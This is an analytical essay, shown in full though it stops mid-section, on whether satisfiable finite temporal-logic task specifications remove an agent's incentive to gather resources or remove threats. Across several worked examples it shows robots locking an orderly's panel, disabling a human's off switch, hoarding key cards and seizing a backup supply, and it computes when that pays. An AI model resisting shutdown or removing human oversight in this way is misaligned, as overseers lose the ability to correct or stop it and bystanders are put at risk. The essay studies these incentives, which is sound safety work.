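# Do satisfiable temporal-logic task specifications remove the incentive to acquire resources?

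## What is a temporal-logic task specification, and why does it look bounded?

A temporal-logic task specification is a formula that states what must and must not happen while a system runs, and in what order. Computer scientists began using temporal logic in the 1970s to specify concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time. Engineers now also use such formulas to set tasks for robots and for software agents that learn by trial and error. Each run of the system makes the formula either true or false.

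According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources, keep itself running and remove whatever might get in its way. A finite task with a yes-or-no result looks like an exception, and some research programmes on safe AI rely on specifications of this kind.

### A delivery task in words and in symbols

Consider a robot that carries medicine from a hospital's store to a ward. It must reach the ward within T steps, and it must not enter the isolation room before it gets there. Write *g* for "the robot is at the ward" and *h* for "the robot is in the isolation room". The formula is

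$$\neg h \;\mathsf{U}\; g$$

or "not *h* until *g*", over a run of T steps. This is a reach-avoid specification: the demand to reach a target without first entering a forbidden state, usually by a deadline. The number of steps, T, is the horizon.

Whether a run satisfies the formula depends on a model of the building. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. A state is everything the model records about one moment, which here might include the robot's position, its battery charge and which doors are open. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each state has a label, which is the set of named facts that are true in it. The label is {*g*} when the robot is in the ward, {*h*} when it is in the isolation room, and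 the empty set when it is in an ordinary stretch of corridor. A run's trace is the sequence of labels it produces.

The truth of the formula depends only on the trace. The formula does not mention battery charge, so a full battery matters only if it changes the robot's chance of reaching the ward.

A policy is the rule by which the robot picks its actions. *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (Wells, Kavraki and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy as a rule that can depend on the whole path so far. A policy that depends only on the current state is called stationary.

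Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds its formulas from named facts, the connectives "not" and "and", and two temporal operators, "next" and "until". "Eventually" and "always" are abbreviations. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, gave the following meanings for a trace that stops:

- Next, $\mathsf{X}\varphi$, is true at position *i* if the trace has a position *i* + 1 and φ is true there.
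- Until, $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$, is true at position *i* if ψ is true at some position *j*, with *j* no earlier than *i*, and φ is true at every position from *i* up to but not including *j*.
- Eventually, $\mathsf{F}\varphi$, abbreviates $\mathit{true}\;\mathsf{U}\;\varphi$: φ is true at some position from here to the end.
- Always, $\mathsf{G}\varphi$, abbreviates $\neg\mathsf{F}\neg\varphi$: φ is true at every position from here to the end.

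A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position. "Until" requires its second condition to become true at some step, so a robot that stays out of the isolation room for all T steps but never reaches the ward has failed.

Nesting these operators produces longer tasks. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) is a set of test environments for agents that learn from such formulas. One of its tasks, for a robot among coloured zones, is $\neg g\,\mathsf{U}\,((b \lor m) \land (\neg g\,\mathsf{U}\,y))$. The robot must avoid green until it reaches blue or magenta, and from there avoid green until it reaches yellow.

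The finite-trace version of the logic is called LTLf. The original LTL has the same syntax but applies to infinite traces, so the same formula can set a very different goal. On an infinite trace, $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,d$, "always eventually at the dock", requires the robot to be at the dock infinitely often. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace, the formula only requires the robot to be at the dock at the last step. So part of the boundedness of these goals comes from the choice of finite traces rather than from the formulas.

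There are also two conventions for when a finite run counts as a success. In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024), runs have a fixed length and the whole trace must satisfy the formula. Wells and colleagues instead count a run as a success as soon as some initial part of it satisfies the formula, which suits a system that can declare itself finished. The two conventions agree for $\neg h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$, because once the robot has reached the ward with $h$ false until then, the formula is settled, meaning that nothing later can change its truth value.

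The two conventions give different results for a very similar formula. In their tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) write a warehouse robot's task as "eventually at the target, and always clear of obstacles". Under the fixed-length convention, the robot must stay clear of obstacles until the horizon, even after it arrives. Under the other convention, it has nothing left to do once it arrives. Two engineers could translate the same English sentence in these two ways without noticing that one robot still has a condition to maintain after the delivery.

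A policy in an uncertain building can produce many different runs, so the natural measure of a policy is its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run satisfies the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues define this as the average score over the runs the policy produces, where a run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. An optimal policy is one with the highest average.

### Why the goal depends on history

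Suppose two robots are at the ward at step 9. One came straight down the corridor and has succeeded, while the other cut through the isolation room and has failed. If the model's state records only position, both robots are in the same state, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action would be the same for both if they took the same action. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a robot must go to a place and come back. Halfway along the route, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already reached that place.

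*Do It for HER* (2026), a paper on learning from temporal-logic rewards, calls this a non-Markovian-reward decision process, which is an ordinary MDP except that the reward depends on the entire history of states and actions.

The standard fix is to give the model a small memory in the form of an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the trace one label at a time. For the delivery task it needs three states, *pending*, *delivered* and *failed*, and it starts in *pending*. From there, it moves to *delivered* if a label contains *g*, moves to *failed* if a label contains *h* but not *g*, and otherwise stays in *pending*. It never leaves *delivered* or *failed*. To handle the deadline, we add a counter of the steps left, and the automaton moves from *pending* to *failed* when the counter runs out.

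Each state of the product process pairs a state of the building with a state of the automaton, as in (corridor, *pending*, four steps left). The history-dependent goal then becomes the ordinary goal of reaching any state whose automaton part is *delivered*. Wells and colleagues solve for the best policy with standard tools for maximizing the chance of reaching a set of states. This policy is stationary on the product process but history-dependent in the original building.

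The memory can get large. Wells and colleagues computed the automaton for a grid-world task with *n* places to visit in any order and some cells to avoid. It had 10 states for three places and 1,026 for ten, about one for every subset of places already visited. In the worst case, the running time of their method grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula.

The construction turns a logical goal into the problem of reaching certain states with the highest possible probability. Any action that raises that probability is useful, whether or not it appears in the formula, and this can include acquiring resources.

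### Four meanings of "the task can be satisfied"

People who call a task satisfiable may mean any of four things, and the case for expecting modest behaviour differs a good deal between them.

De Giacomo and Vardi use *satisfiable* in the logician's sense, meaning that at least one possible trace makes the formula true, whatever the state of the building. $\neg h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$ is satisfiable because the one-step trace {*g*} satisfies it, so it remains satisfiable even if the ward is blocked off.

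A formula is *realizable* if some strategy makes it true whatever the environment does, even if an opponent chooses the outcome of every uncertain event.

*Satisfiable with probability 1* is weaker than realizable, because a realizable task must be achievable even if an opponent, rather than chance, picks the outcomes. Jothimurugan and colleagues give an example with four states. From the start, one action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. The other leads to a waiting state, from which each further step has a small probability ε of reaching the goal. With no deadline, the first action succeeds with probability 0.5 and waiting succeeds with probability 1. The task is not realizable, because an opponent could keep the agent waiting forever.

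A deadline can make the gamble the better choice. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent has five steps. It spends one step entering the waiting state and has four chances left, so waiting succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34, which is worse than the gamble. Waiting becomes better only at eight steps, when it succeeds with probability about 0.52, and its success probability stays below 1 however long the deadline. In a finite MDP with a fixed horizon, a specification can be satisfied with probability 1 exactly when it is realizable, because there are only finitely many possible runs, each with positive probability, and a single failing run therefore brings the success probability below 1.

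Many of the remaining specifications are *satisfiable with some maximum probability below 1*. Suppose the delivery robot has two routes, each of which uses up all T steps, so it can't try again. If it takes the corridor, it reaches the ward with probability 0.6, and otherwise the crowd pushes it into the isolation room. If it takes the lift, it reaches the ward with probability 0.5, and otherwise it is still between floors when time runs out. A robot that takes the corridor with probability *p* and the lift the rest of the time succeeds with probability 0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 1, so the formula is satisfiable with a maximum probability of 0.6.

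| The building | Satisfiable | Realizable | Probability 1 | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor, ample time | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Door that opens at random on each try, no deadline | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| Crowded corridor or slow lift, T steps | yes | no | no | 0.6 |
| Bricked-up ward | yes | no | no | 0 |

The maximum depends on both the formula and the building. If the robot gains another option, such as a detour to fetch a key to a safer route, the maximum may rise above 0.6 even though the formula has not changed.

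Wells and colleagues tried more than 70 randomly generated pairs of formulas and grid worlds, and found only one where the maximum probability of satisfying the formula fell strictly between 0 and 1. This is weak evidence that the room for improvement is usually nil, because random formulas are mostly trivial or hopeless, and the researchers discarded them as test cases for that reason. They instead wrote reach-and-avoid tasks by hand for a robot that slips sideways with probability 0.1 in each direction, and so risks ending up in a forbidden cell whenever it moves alongside one.

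An agent is *satiable* if, once its task is done, no action could still raise its objective. None of the four claims means this, despite the similar wording. The robot in the crowded building is satiable after a clean delivery, because the formula is then settled, but before the delivery it faces a 40 per cent chance of failure. A robot on an endless patrol, by contrast, may satisfy its formula with probability 1 and still never be done.

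Even a goal that looks satiable may not be. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) describes an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could spend further resources on repeatedly checking that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each test adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as testing has no relevant downside and no other action has higher expected utility. This doubt cannot arise in the product process, because the policy has access to the true state of the building and of the automaton, but a physical robot with imperfect sensors is not guaranteed that access.

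### The argument that these goals seem to escape

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different agents will pursue the same few subgoals, because those subgoals help with a wide range of final goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The reasoning is that matter, energy, space and time are useful for almost any goal, and that a system achieves nothing once it is switched off. Bostrom put the thesis in terms of probability, arguing that attaining certain instrumental values would "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals and in many situations. The values he listed are self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement,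 better technology and resource acquisition. He added that an agent without an easy way to get resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that they aren't worth the effort.

The usual examples in this literature are open-ended. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible, and Bostrom writes of agents that maximize paperclips or calculate the digits of pi indefinitely. There is always another game to win or digit to calculate, and more hardware lets the agent do more of either. "Deliver the medicine by step T" is not open-ended, and there are three reasons to think that the argument about acquiring resources does not apply to it.

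A temporal-logic task specification looks bounded partly because success is all or nothing. A run that satisfies the formula scores 1, and extra equipment cannot make a successful delivery score any higher.

Another reason the specification looks bounded is that the task ends. Much of the value of resources comes from using them over a long future, and Omohundro's robot benefits from acquiring them quickly because it can then use them for longer. The delivery robot has no use for resources after step T, or after its formula is settled if that happens earlier.

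Finally, once the specification is satisfied, more of anything earns no extra credit. Ten deliveries score the same as one, and a robot that arrives with many spare batteries scores the same as one that arrives with none. By contrast, an agent whose score is the number of paperclips can always score higher with more of them.

All three points correctly describe how a finished run scores. But the robot chooses among policies, not finished runs, and it ranks policies by their average score, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Arguments about ordinary reward-maximizing agents can still apply to it, even though its goal is a logical formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues show that, for a fixed horizon H, the formula has the same optimal policies as a reward given after H steps that is 1 if the run satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise. The delivery robot is therefore an ordinary maximizer of expected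 reward whose reward takes only two values. Bostrom's wording fits it almost exactly, because the robot maximizes the chance of its goal being realized.

A bounded score does not settle whether an agent has an incentive to acquire resources. That depends on whether, under a given specification and in a given environment, the agent can raise its probability of success by first acquiring resources or removing a threat.

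## Why would an agent with a finite task gather resources or remove threats?

Two informal examples, a robot that fetches coffee and a broom that fills a cauldron, made it well known that an agent with a finite task can have a reason to gather resources or remove threats. Like the hospital robot's delivery, each task is either done or not done.

### The coffee robot and the broom

The coffee robot example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he responds to the suggestion that designers could avoid trouble by not giving machines human goals such as self-preservation. He argues that a coffee-fetching robot has to avoid death, even though death isn't bad in itself for the robot, because a dead robot can't fetch coffee.

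In 2019 Russell restated the example as an MDP in a Facebook argument, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A human has "some probability, however small" of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the optimal policy always includes pressing the button.

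The broom example comes from *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google (Soares, 2017). It uses the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and then can't stop it. In the transcript, the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Extra buckets don't raise the score, so the goal looks as bounded as the delivery.

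But the broom maximizes its expected score, which is the probability that the cauldron is full. Soares argued that even if the broom is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full, it will look for ways to use any spare resources to raise that probability slightly. For example, it might keep fetching water in case the cauldron has a leak.

### The argument, premise by premise

Call a policy *modest* if it takes no detour, meaning that it doesn't acquire resources or remove threats beyond what the formula requires. Let $p_M$ be the highest satisfaction probability of any modest policy, and let $p^*$ be the highest of any policy at all. The agent has an incentive to take a detour exactly when $p^* > p_M$. The argument that this will happen has five premises:

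1. The agent maximizes its satisfaction probability.
2. The best modest policy can fail.
3. Some detour lowers the total risk of failure, including the risk that the agent runs during the detour.
4. The detour leaves enough time to finish the task before the deadline.
5. The detour does not make the formula false.

If all five are true, some policy with a detour beats every modest policy, so every optimal policy takes a detour of some kind, though not necessarily the one anyone had in mind. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that to predict an agent will use a particular strategy, one has to show that nothing else works better, not just that the strategy helps. For example, paying $20,000 for a plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would paying $400.

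The satisfaction probability already takes account of the deadline and the formula, but listing them as separate premises lets an engineer check each one.

### Removing a threat: a worked example

Suppose the hospital robot needs three steps to reach the ward. An orderly sometimes switches off robots that get in his way, and robots sometimes break down. Together these create a 2 per cent risk at each step that the run fails. The robot can first spend two steps locking the panel that the orderly uses. The risk stays at 2 per cent a step while it does this, then falls to 0.1 per cent because only breakdowns remain.

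$$\text{Direct: } 0.98^3 \approx 0.9412 \qquad\qquad \text{Lock the panel first: } 0.98^2 \times 0.999^3 \approx 0.9575$$

The detour makes the run longer, but the robot now faces the 2 per cent risk on two steps instead of three, which raises its chance of success by about 1.6 percentage points. Neither the orderly nor the panel appears in the formula $\neg h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$, and locking the panel only adds two empty labels to the trace of a successful run.

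The whole detour takes five steps, so the robot should take it if T is at least 5. If T is 3 or 4, a robot that locks the panel cannot reach the ward in time, so the direct route is best. In *The Veto Variable*, a paper on why an AI system might try to weaken human control over it, Clark (2026) writes that reducing the chance of human intervention is valuable to a wide range of agents, but that this value is an incentive only if some worthwhile action is available, and otherwise "a regret". With T at 4, the robot would do better if the panel were already locked, but it cannot lock the panel itself and still reach the ward in time.

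Longer tasks justify longer detours. On a ten-step route with the same risks, the direct policy succeeds with probability 0.817, and locking the panel first raises this to 0.951. In general, a detour of *d* steps before a route of *n* steps pays if

$$0.98^d \times 0.999^n > 0.98^n$$

which means that *d* must be less than about 0.95*n*. On the three-step route, a detour of three steps would already be too long, with a success probability of 0.9384. On the ten-step route, even a nine-step detour would pay. So a short task does limit the detours worth taking, although it doesn't rule them out.

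### Where the argument can break down

Almost any plan in the physical world can fail, but this affects the agent's choice only if its model includes the failure and a way to prevent it. If the hospital's engineers leave the orderly and the panel out of the MDP, the computed policy will be to go straight to the ward. Arbital similarly argues that an agent will treat computing power as useful only if it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more with more resources. A simple controller can therefore have no reason to gather resources or remove threats because its model is crude, while a more capable agent with the same formula does have one.

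Russell claims that the robot will press the button "however small" the risk of being switched off. This is true for an ideal button, which takes one step to press and removes the risk completely. Let *r* be the risk of being switched off at each step before the button is pressed, and let *n* be the number of steps in the direct route. The robot succeeds with probability $1 - r$ if it presses first and $(1-r)^n$ if it goes directly. Pressing first is better for every positive *r*, provided *n* is at least two and there is time to press.

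The claim fails if pressing is itself risky. If pressing has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending the run, then on a three-step route it is worthwhile only when *r* is above about 0.05 per cent.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador raised this problem in the 2019 debate. He argued that unless a robot is omnipotent, killing humans is very risky for it, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that he had only described the optimal policy in the MDP he had defined. His toy MDP shows that the incentive can exist without any survival instinct, which is compatible with Zador's objection that the real world may have different numbers. In the hospital example, locking the panel is no longer worthwhile if the risk during those two steps rises from 2 per cent a step to more than about 2.8 per cent.

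Zador also said that an omnipotent robot would have many other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. This is a good objection to the prediction that the robot would commit murder, but it doesn't make the robot any easier to control. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he is trying to avoid.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Russell that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and you can turn it off. That is correct if the delivery satisfies the formula whatever happens afterwards and the robot knows that it has delivered. But the robot gains from locking the panel only during the steps before delivery, so LeCun's reply does not affect that gain.

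**The formula.** LeCun's other main reply was that designers would have to be very foolish to leave out safeguard terms. In temporal logic, a safeguard is easy to write once someone has thought of it. If *l* stands for "the panel is locked", the formula becomes

$$\neg(h \lor l)\;\mathsf{U}\;g$$

and a robot that locks the panel has failed. The direct route is again the best, at 0.9412. But the new formula only rules out detours that make *l* true before the robot arrives. If the robot can shut the orderly in a side room in two steps, with the same effect on the risk, it will do that instead and succeed with probability 0.9575. In the debate, Richard Mallah objected that there are too many such caveats to add each one explicitly.

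An engineer can't forbid all attempts to reduce risk either. Soares borrows another example from Russell, in which a robot sent to buy milk takes the safer of two paths because it can't fetch the milk if it's destroyed. Most people would want the robot to do this. But the same calculation also favours locking the panel, and the original delivery formula doesn't distinguish between the two actions.

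An agent may also not treat its stated goal as final. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. A rational human stops the robot only when the action would be bad for her, so the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. It does strictly better if the action might turn out to be either good or bad.

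A robot that maximizes the probability of satisfying a fixed formula has no such uncertainty about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot is certain what the human wants, letting her decide whether to switch it off is optimal only if she is rational. For example, an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. Such uncertainty is therefore a way out of the argument, but it requires replacing the fixed formula as the agent's objective.

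### Gathering resources: repeated attempts

The same reasoning applies to resources. Suppose the corridor is now safe, but the ward has a lock that takes single-use key cards. Each card works with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The store has many cards, which other robots also need. A robot with *k* cards fails only if all of them fail, so without a deadline its success probability is

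$$1 - 0.1^k$$

The second card adds 0.09, the third adds 0.009 and the fourth adds 0.0009. Each gain is a tenth of the previous one, but none is zero, so a robot that can collect cards without any penalty does better with every extra card. Arbital describes an extreme version in which an agent tries to maximize the probability that a button gets pressed. For every plan that succeeds with probability 0.999…, there is another that uses up one more star and is slightly more likely to succeed.

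This depends on the attempts failing independently. Soares describes how NASA has three teams write the same software separately and lets the three programs vote, because they are unlikely to have a bug in the same place. If they did share a bug, the extra programs wouldn't help. Similarly, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the ward's lock is broken, in which case no card works. To keep the success probability of a single card at 0.9, let each card work with probability 0.947 when the lock is sound. The robot's success probability with *k* cards is then about

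$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.0526^k)$$

which never reaches 0.95. More cards still help, but by less and less, and most of the remaining risk comes from the lock. The robot now has more to gain from a different detour, such as fetching tools to repair the lock.

A deadline has a stronger effect. Suppose the robot has ten steps in total, and the lock works properly again. Picking up each card takes one step, walking to the ward takes three, and trying each card takes one.

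| Cards collected | Independent cards, no deadline | 5 per cent chance of a broken lock, no deadline | Independent cards, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.9474 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.9499 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.94999 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.99999 | 0.9499996 | 0.99 |

With ten steps, the robot gains nothing from a fourth card, because it has time to try only three. A fifth card makes things worse, because picking it up uses a step the robot could have spent at the door.

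Even without a deadline, a small risk attached to each card would stop the robot from hoarding them. If picking up each card carries a 2 per cent risk of ending the run, the success probability is 0.882 with one card, 0.951 with two and 0.940 with three, so the best policy is to take two. Acquiring more helps only while the risk of getting the next unit is smaller than its shrinking benefit. I think this is the weakest point in arguments that a finite task leads to ever-growing resource use, though a very capable agent might make the risk of each further acquisition extremely small.

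### How much a detour can gain

No probability can exceed 1, so the gain from the best detour has a simple limit:

$$p^* - p_M \le 1 - p_M$$

A detour can't gain more than the probability that the best modest policy fails. In the example with the orderly, the limit is 0.0588 and the actual gain is 0.0163.

The detour's own risk sets a tighter limit on the gain. If the robot gets through the detour with probability *s*, its overall chance of success is at most *s*, so the detour can add at most $s - p_M$, which here is 0.9604 − 0.9412, or 0.0192. A detour at least as risky as the direct plan therefore can't raise the chance of success. If a broom already has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, any detour with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the task lowers that chance. This counts against drastic and dangerous measures when the task is already nearly certain to succeed, but not against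 quiet and safe ones.

The gain from a detour can also reach the limit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human whose decision is a random event, unrelated to how good the robot's action is. If the action is worth 1 and she allows it with probability *p*, waiting for her decision is worth *p* and bypassing her is worth 1, so the robot gains the full $1 - p$ by bypassing her. If she never switches the robot off, *p* is 1 and the two choices are equally good.

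The same kind of tie occurs whenever a modest policy succeeds with probability 1. If the corridor is completely safe and the robot has ten steps, it can go straight to the ward or lock the panel first. Both policies satisfy the formula with probability 1, so both are optimal, and the formula neither rewards nor penalizes locking the panel.

The choice between them then depends on something else, such as the order in which the planning software considers actions, or a discount that makes earlier success worth more. A tight deadline can also break the tie, since the robot can't do both in only four steps. So if an engineer shows that a task can be completed with probability 1, detours are unnecessary, but the controller may still take them.

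### Why a tiny gain can decide the choice

The limit applies to the gain in probability but not to the harm a detour causes. An exact maximizer compares policies by a single number and picks the policy with the higher one, however small the difference.

Suppose the hospital scored the robot by its satisfaction probability minus a penalty λ for locking the panel. The robot would lock the panel if λ were below 0.0163 and leave it alone if λ were above that. A robot that only maximizes the satisfaction probability of $\neg h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$ has λ = 0. It would lock the panel to raise that probability by one in a million, even if this put patients in danger, as long as the danger didn't affect the delivery.

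The broom example shows how much a missing term can matter. In the MIRI transcript, Mickey's score would include −10 for a flooded workshop, along with many other terms that are missing from the broom's score. Suppose extra buckets would raise the probability of a full cauldron from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, which is worth 0.0009 points. With the flooding penalty, the buckets would be worth fetching only if they added less than a 0.009 per cent chance of a flood. Without it, the broom would fetch them even if a flood were certain, unless the flood would also empty the cauldron.

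A chess machine trying to win a single game also has a bounded goal, but it can still benefit from cheating if it might lose. Clark quotes the standard AI textbook, which describes a machine blackmailing its opponent or hijacking extra computing power as "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective for the machine".

### What if the agent doesn't maximize exactly?

No real agent compares every possible policy. Soares therefore describes the broom's decision rule as "sorta-argmax", meaning it looks for an action with a high expected score but may not find the best one. Clark likewise requires only that the agent's behaviour be close to maximizing some objective.

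Suppose an agent accepts any policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the maximum. If the best detour raises that probability by more than ε over the best modest policy, the agent must take a detour. Otherwise, the best modest policy is also acceptable. In the orderly example, assuming that locking the panel is the best available detour, an agent with ε = 0.01 must take a detour, while an agent with ε = 0.02 may go straight to the ward.

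But the agent may not go straight to the ward, even though it is allowed to. With ε at 0.02, every policy with a success probability of at least 0.9375 is acceptable. The three-step version of the detour succeeds with probability 0.9384, so a careless maximizer can take it even though going directly is more likely to succeed. Threshold objectives also permit a modest policy without requiring one.

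Agents that learn from experience also have trouble detecting small gains. An agent would need about 1,400 runs of each policy for the expected difference between success rates of 0.9412 and 0.9575 to be twice its standard error. Telling 0.999 from 0.9999 would take about 5,400 runs of each, and 0.9999 from 0.99999 about 54,000. Such an agent may never discover that five key cards are better than four. An agent that plans with an accurate model can calculate the difference without trying either policy.

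In a related objection, LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. He cited orangutans, which are not social animals and don't try to dominate others. He may be right about animals and some trained agents, but an agent that plans can pursue a subgoal without a separate drive for it. Arbital compares such an agent to a traveller who buys a plane ticket because the trip requires it. The traveller has no general urge to buy tickets, and wouldn't buy one if they could make the trip on foot.

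## Which specifications leave an agent with nothing more to gain?

Once the trace so far has settled whether an agent's formula is satisfied, every policy has the same satisfaction probability, so a detour to lock a panel or collect another key card cannot raise the agent's chance of success. The incentive to take such detours can therefore last only until the formula is settled, and when that happens differs a good deal between formulas that look alike.

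### Good and bad prefixes

The relevant distinctions come from work on proving programs correct. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, "the program never stops with a wrong answer" is a safety property, and "the program eventually stops" is a liveness property. A safety property in this technical sense need not protect anyone from harm.

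Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the distinction between safety and liveness precisely in *Defining Liveness*. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable step, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because some continuation would still satisfy it. Many formulas are neither, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the delivery formula $\neg h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$ combines the safety property "the robot does not enter the isolation room before it reaches the ward" with the liveness property "the robot eventually reaches the ward".

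*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines two terms for infinite traces. A *bad prefix* is a finite beginning of a trace that no continuation can turn into a satisfying trace, and a *good prefix* is one that every continuation turns into a satisfying trace. A formula is settled exactly when the trace so far is a good or bad prefix.

Every trace that violates a safety formula has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that guarantees the violation. A single visit to the isolation room violates "never in the isolation room", but no finite period of staying out guarantees that the formula is true. Every trace that satisfies a co-safety formula has a good prefix, a finite beginning that guarantees satisfaction. A robot satisfies "eventually at the ward" by arriving there, and one that hasn't arrived yet might still do so. "At the dock infinitely often" is neither a safety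 nor a co-safety formula, as *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) points out, and nothing a robot does in finite time can show whether it is true.

A deadline changes the classification, because "at the ward within T steps" has bad prefixes as well as good ones. If the agent hasn't reached the ward after T steps, the specification can never be satisfied. Jothimurugan and colleagues call a specification *finitary* if, for some fixed H, the first H steps always determine whether it is satisfied. They report that these are exactly the specifications for which a learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a number of samples that doesn't depend on the environment's probabilities.

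But not every deadline makes a specification finitary. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) discusses the formula "every request is eventually answered", which has neither good nor bad prefixes. Suppose a hospital tightens it to "the robot answers every call within ten steps". A single late answer makes this formula false, but no number of on-time answers can make it true, because there may always be another call. The robot therefore always has an interest in keeping itself running and well supplied.

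### Six tasks, sorted by when they are settled

In the table, *g* stands for the place the robot must reach, *h* for what it must avoid and *d* for the dock. The first four tasks have a horizon of T steps, and the whole trace must satisfy the formula. The last two apply to infinite traces.

| Task | Formula | Settled as true | Settled as false | What a detour can still improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
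| Reach by T | $\mathsf{F}g$ | on arrival | at T | the chance of arriving, until arrival |
| Reach-avoid by T | $\neg h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$ | on arrival | on meeting *h* first, or at T | the chance of arriving without meeting *h*, until arrival |
| Avoid until T | $\mathsf{G}\neg h$ | at T | on meeting *h* | the risk on every remaining step |
| Reach, then hold until T | $\neg g\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathsf{G}g$ | at T | on leaving *g*, or at T | the chance of arriving, then the risk of having to leave |
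| Avoid forever | $\mathsf{G}\neg h$ | never | on meeting *h* | the chance of ending the risk for good |
| Visit infinitely often | $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$ | never | never | the chance of escaping permanent obstacles |

The formula $\neg g\,\mathsf{U}\,\mathsf{G}g$ requires the robot to reach *g* and stay there from its first arrival onwards. On a finite trace, $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}g$, "eventually always at *g*", only requires the robot to be at *g* at the last step.

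The table gives the moment at which the labels alone determine whether the formula is satisfied. The environment can remove the incentive earlier. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on programs that monitor other systems, describes a system in which either an error or one particular other event occurs, but never both. Once the monitor detects the other event, it can report that no error will ever happen, although the labels so far don't rule one out on their own. Similarly, a robot that must stay out of the isolation room until T has nothing more to gain once it is in a storeroom that nobody can open before T, because its chance of success is already 1.

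This gives a maximizing agent a reason to look for such places. Some are harmless, like a charging dock in an empty corridor. Others exist only if the agent creates them, for example by locking everyone else out.

### How the horizon changes the value of removing a threat

Consider a second robot that looks after a vaccine fridge. Its formula is $\mathsf{G}\neg w$ over T steps, where *w* means "the fridge is too warm". At each step there is a 0.1 per cent risk that a power failure makes the fridge too warm. The robot can reduce this risk to 0.01 per cent by connecting the fridge to the operating theatre's backup supply. Suppose for now that connecting it takes no time.

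The chance that the fridge stays cold is $0.999^T$ on the ordinary supply and $0.9999^T$ on the backup.

| Steps | Ordinary supply | Backup supply | Gain | Largest one-off risk worth taking to connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9950 | 0.9995 | 0.0045 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 0.9048 | 0.9900 | 0.0853 | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.905 | 0.537 | 59% |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 99.99% |

The backup supply raises the robot's chance of success by less than half a percentage point over five steps, but more than doubles it over 1,000 steps. For short horizons, the gain is roughly proportional to the number of steps. It peaks at about 70 percentage points near 2,560 steps, then declines because over very long periods the robot is likely to fail even with the backup.

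The last column shows the largest chance of ruining the task that the robot should accept to make the connection. Zador's objection that drastic measures are too dangerous to be worthwhile is strong for short tasks. A robot with a five-step watch should refuse any connection that has more than a 0.45 per cent chance of destroying the fridge, but with a 1,000-step watch it should accept a chance of up to just over one in two.

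Long detours also cost less under this formula than under a delivery formula. The delivery robot puts off its arrival whenever it does something else, and it may run out of time. The fridge robot has nowhere to be, and it must get through all T steps whatever it does. If connecting the backup takes *d* steps at the old risk, the chance of success is

$$0.999^d \times 0.9999^{T-d}$$

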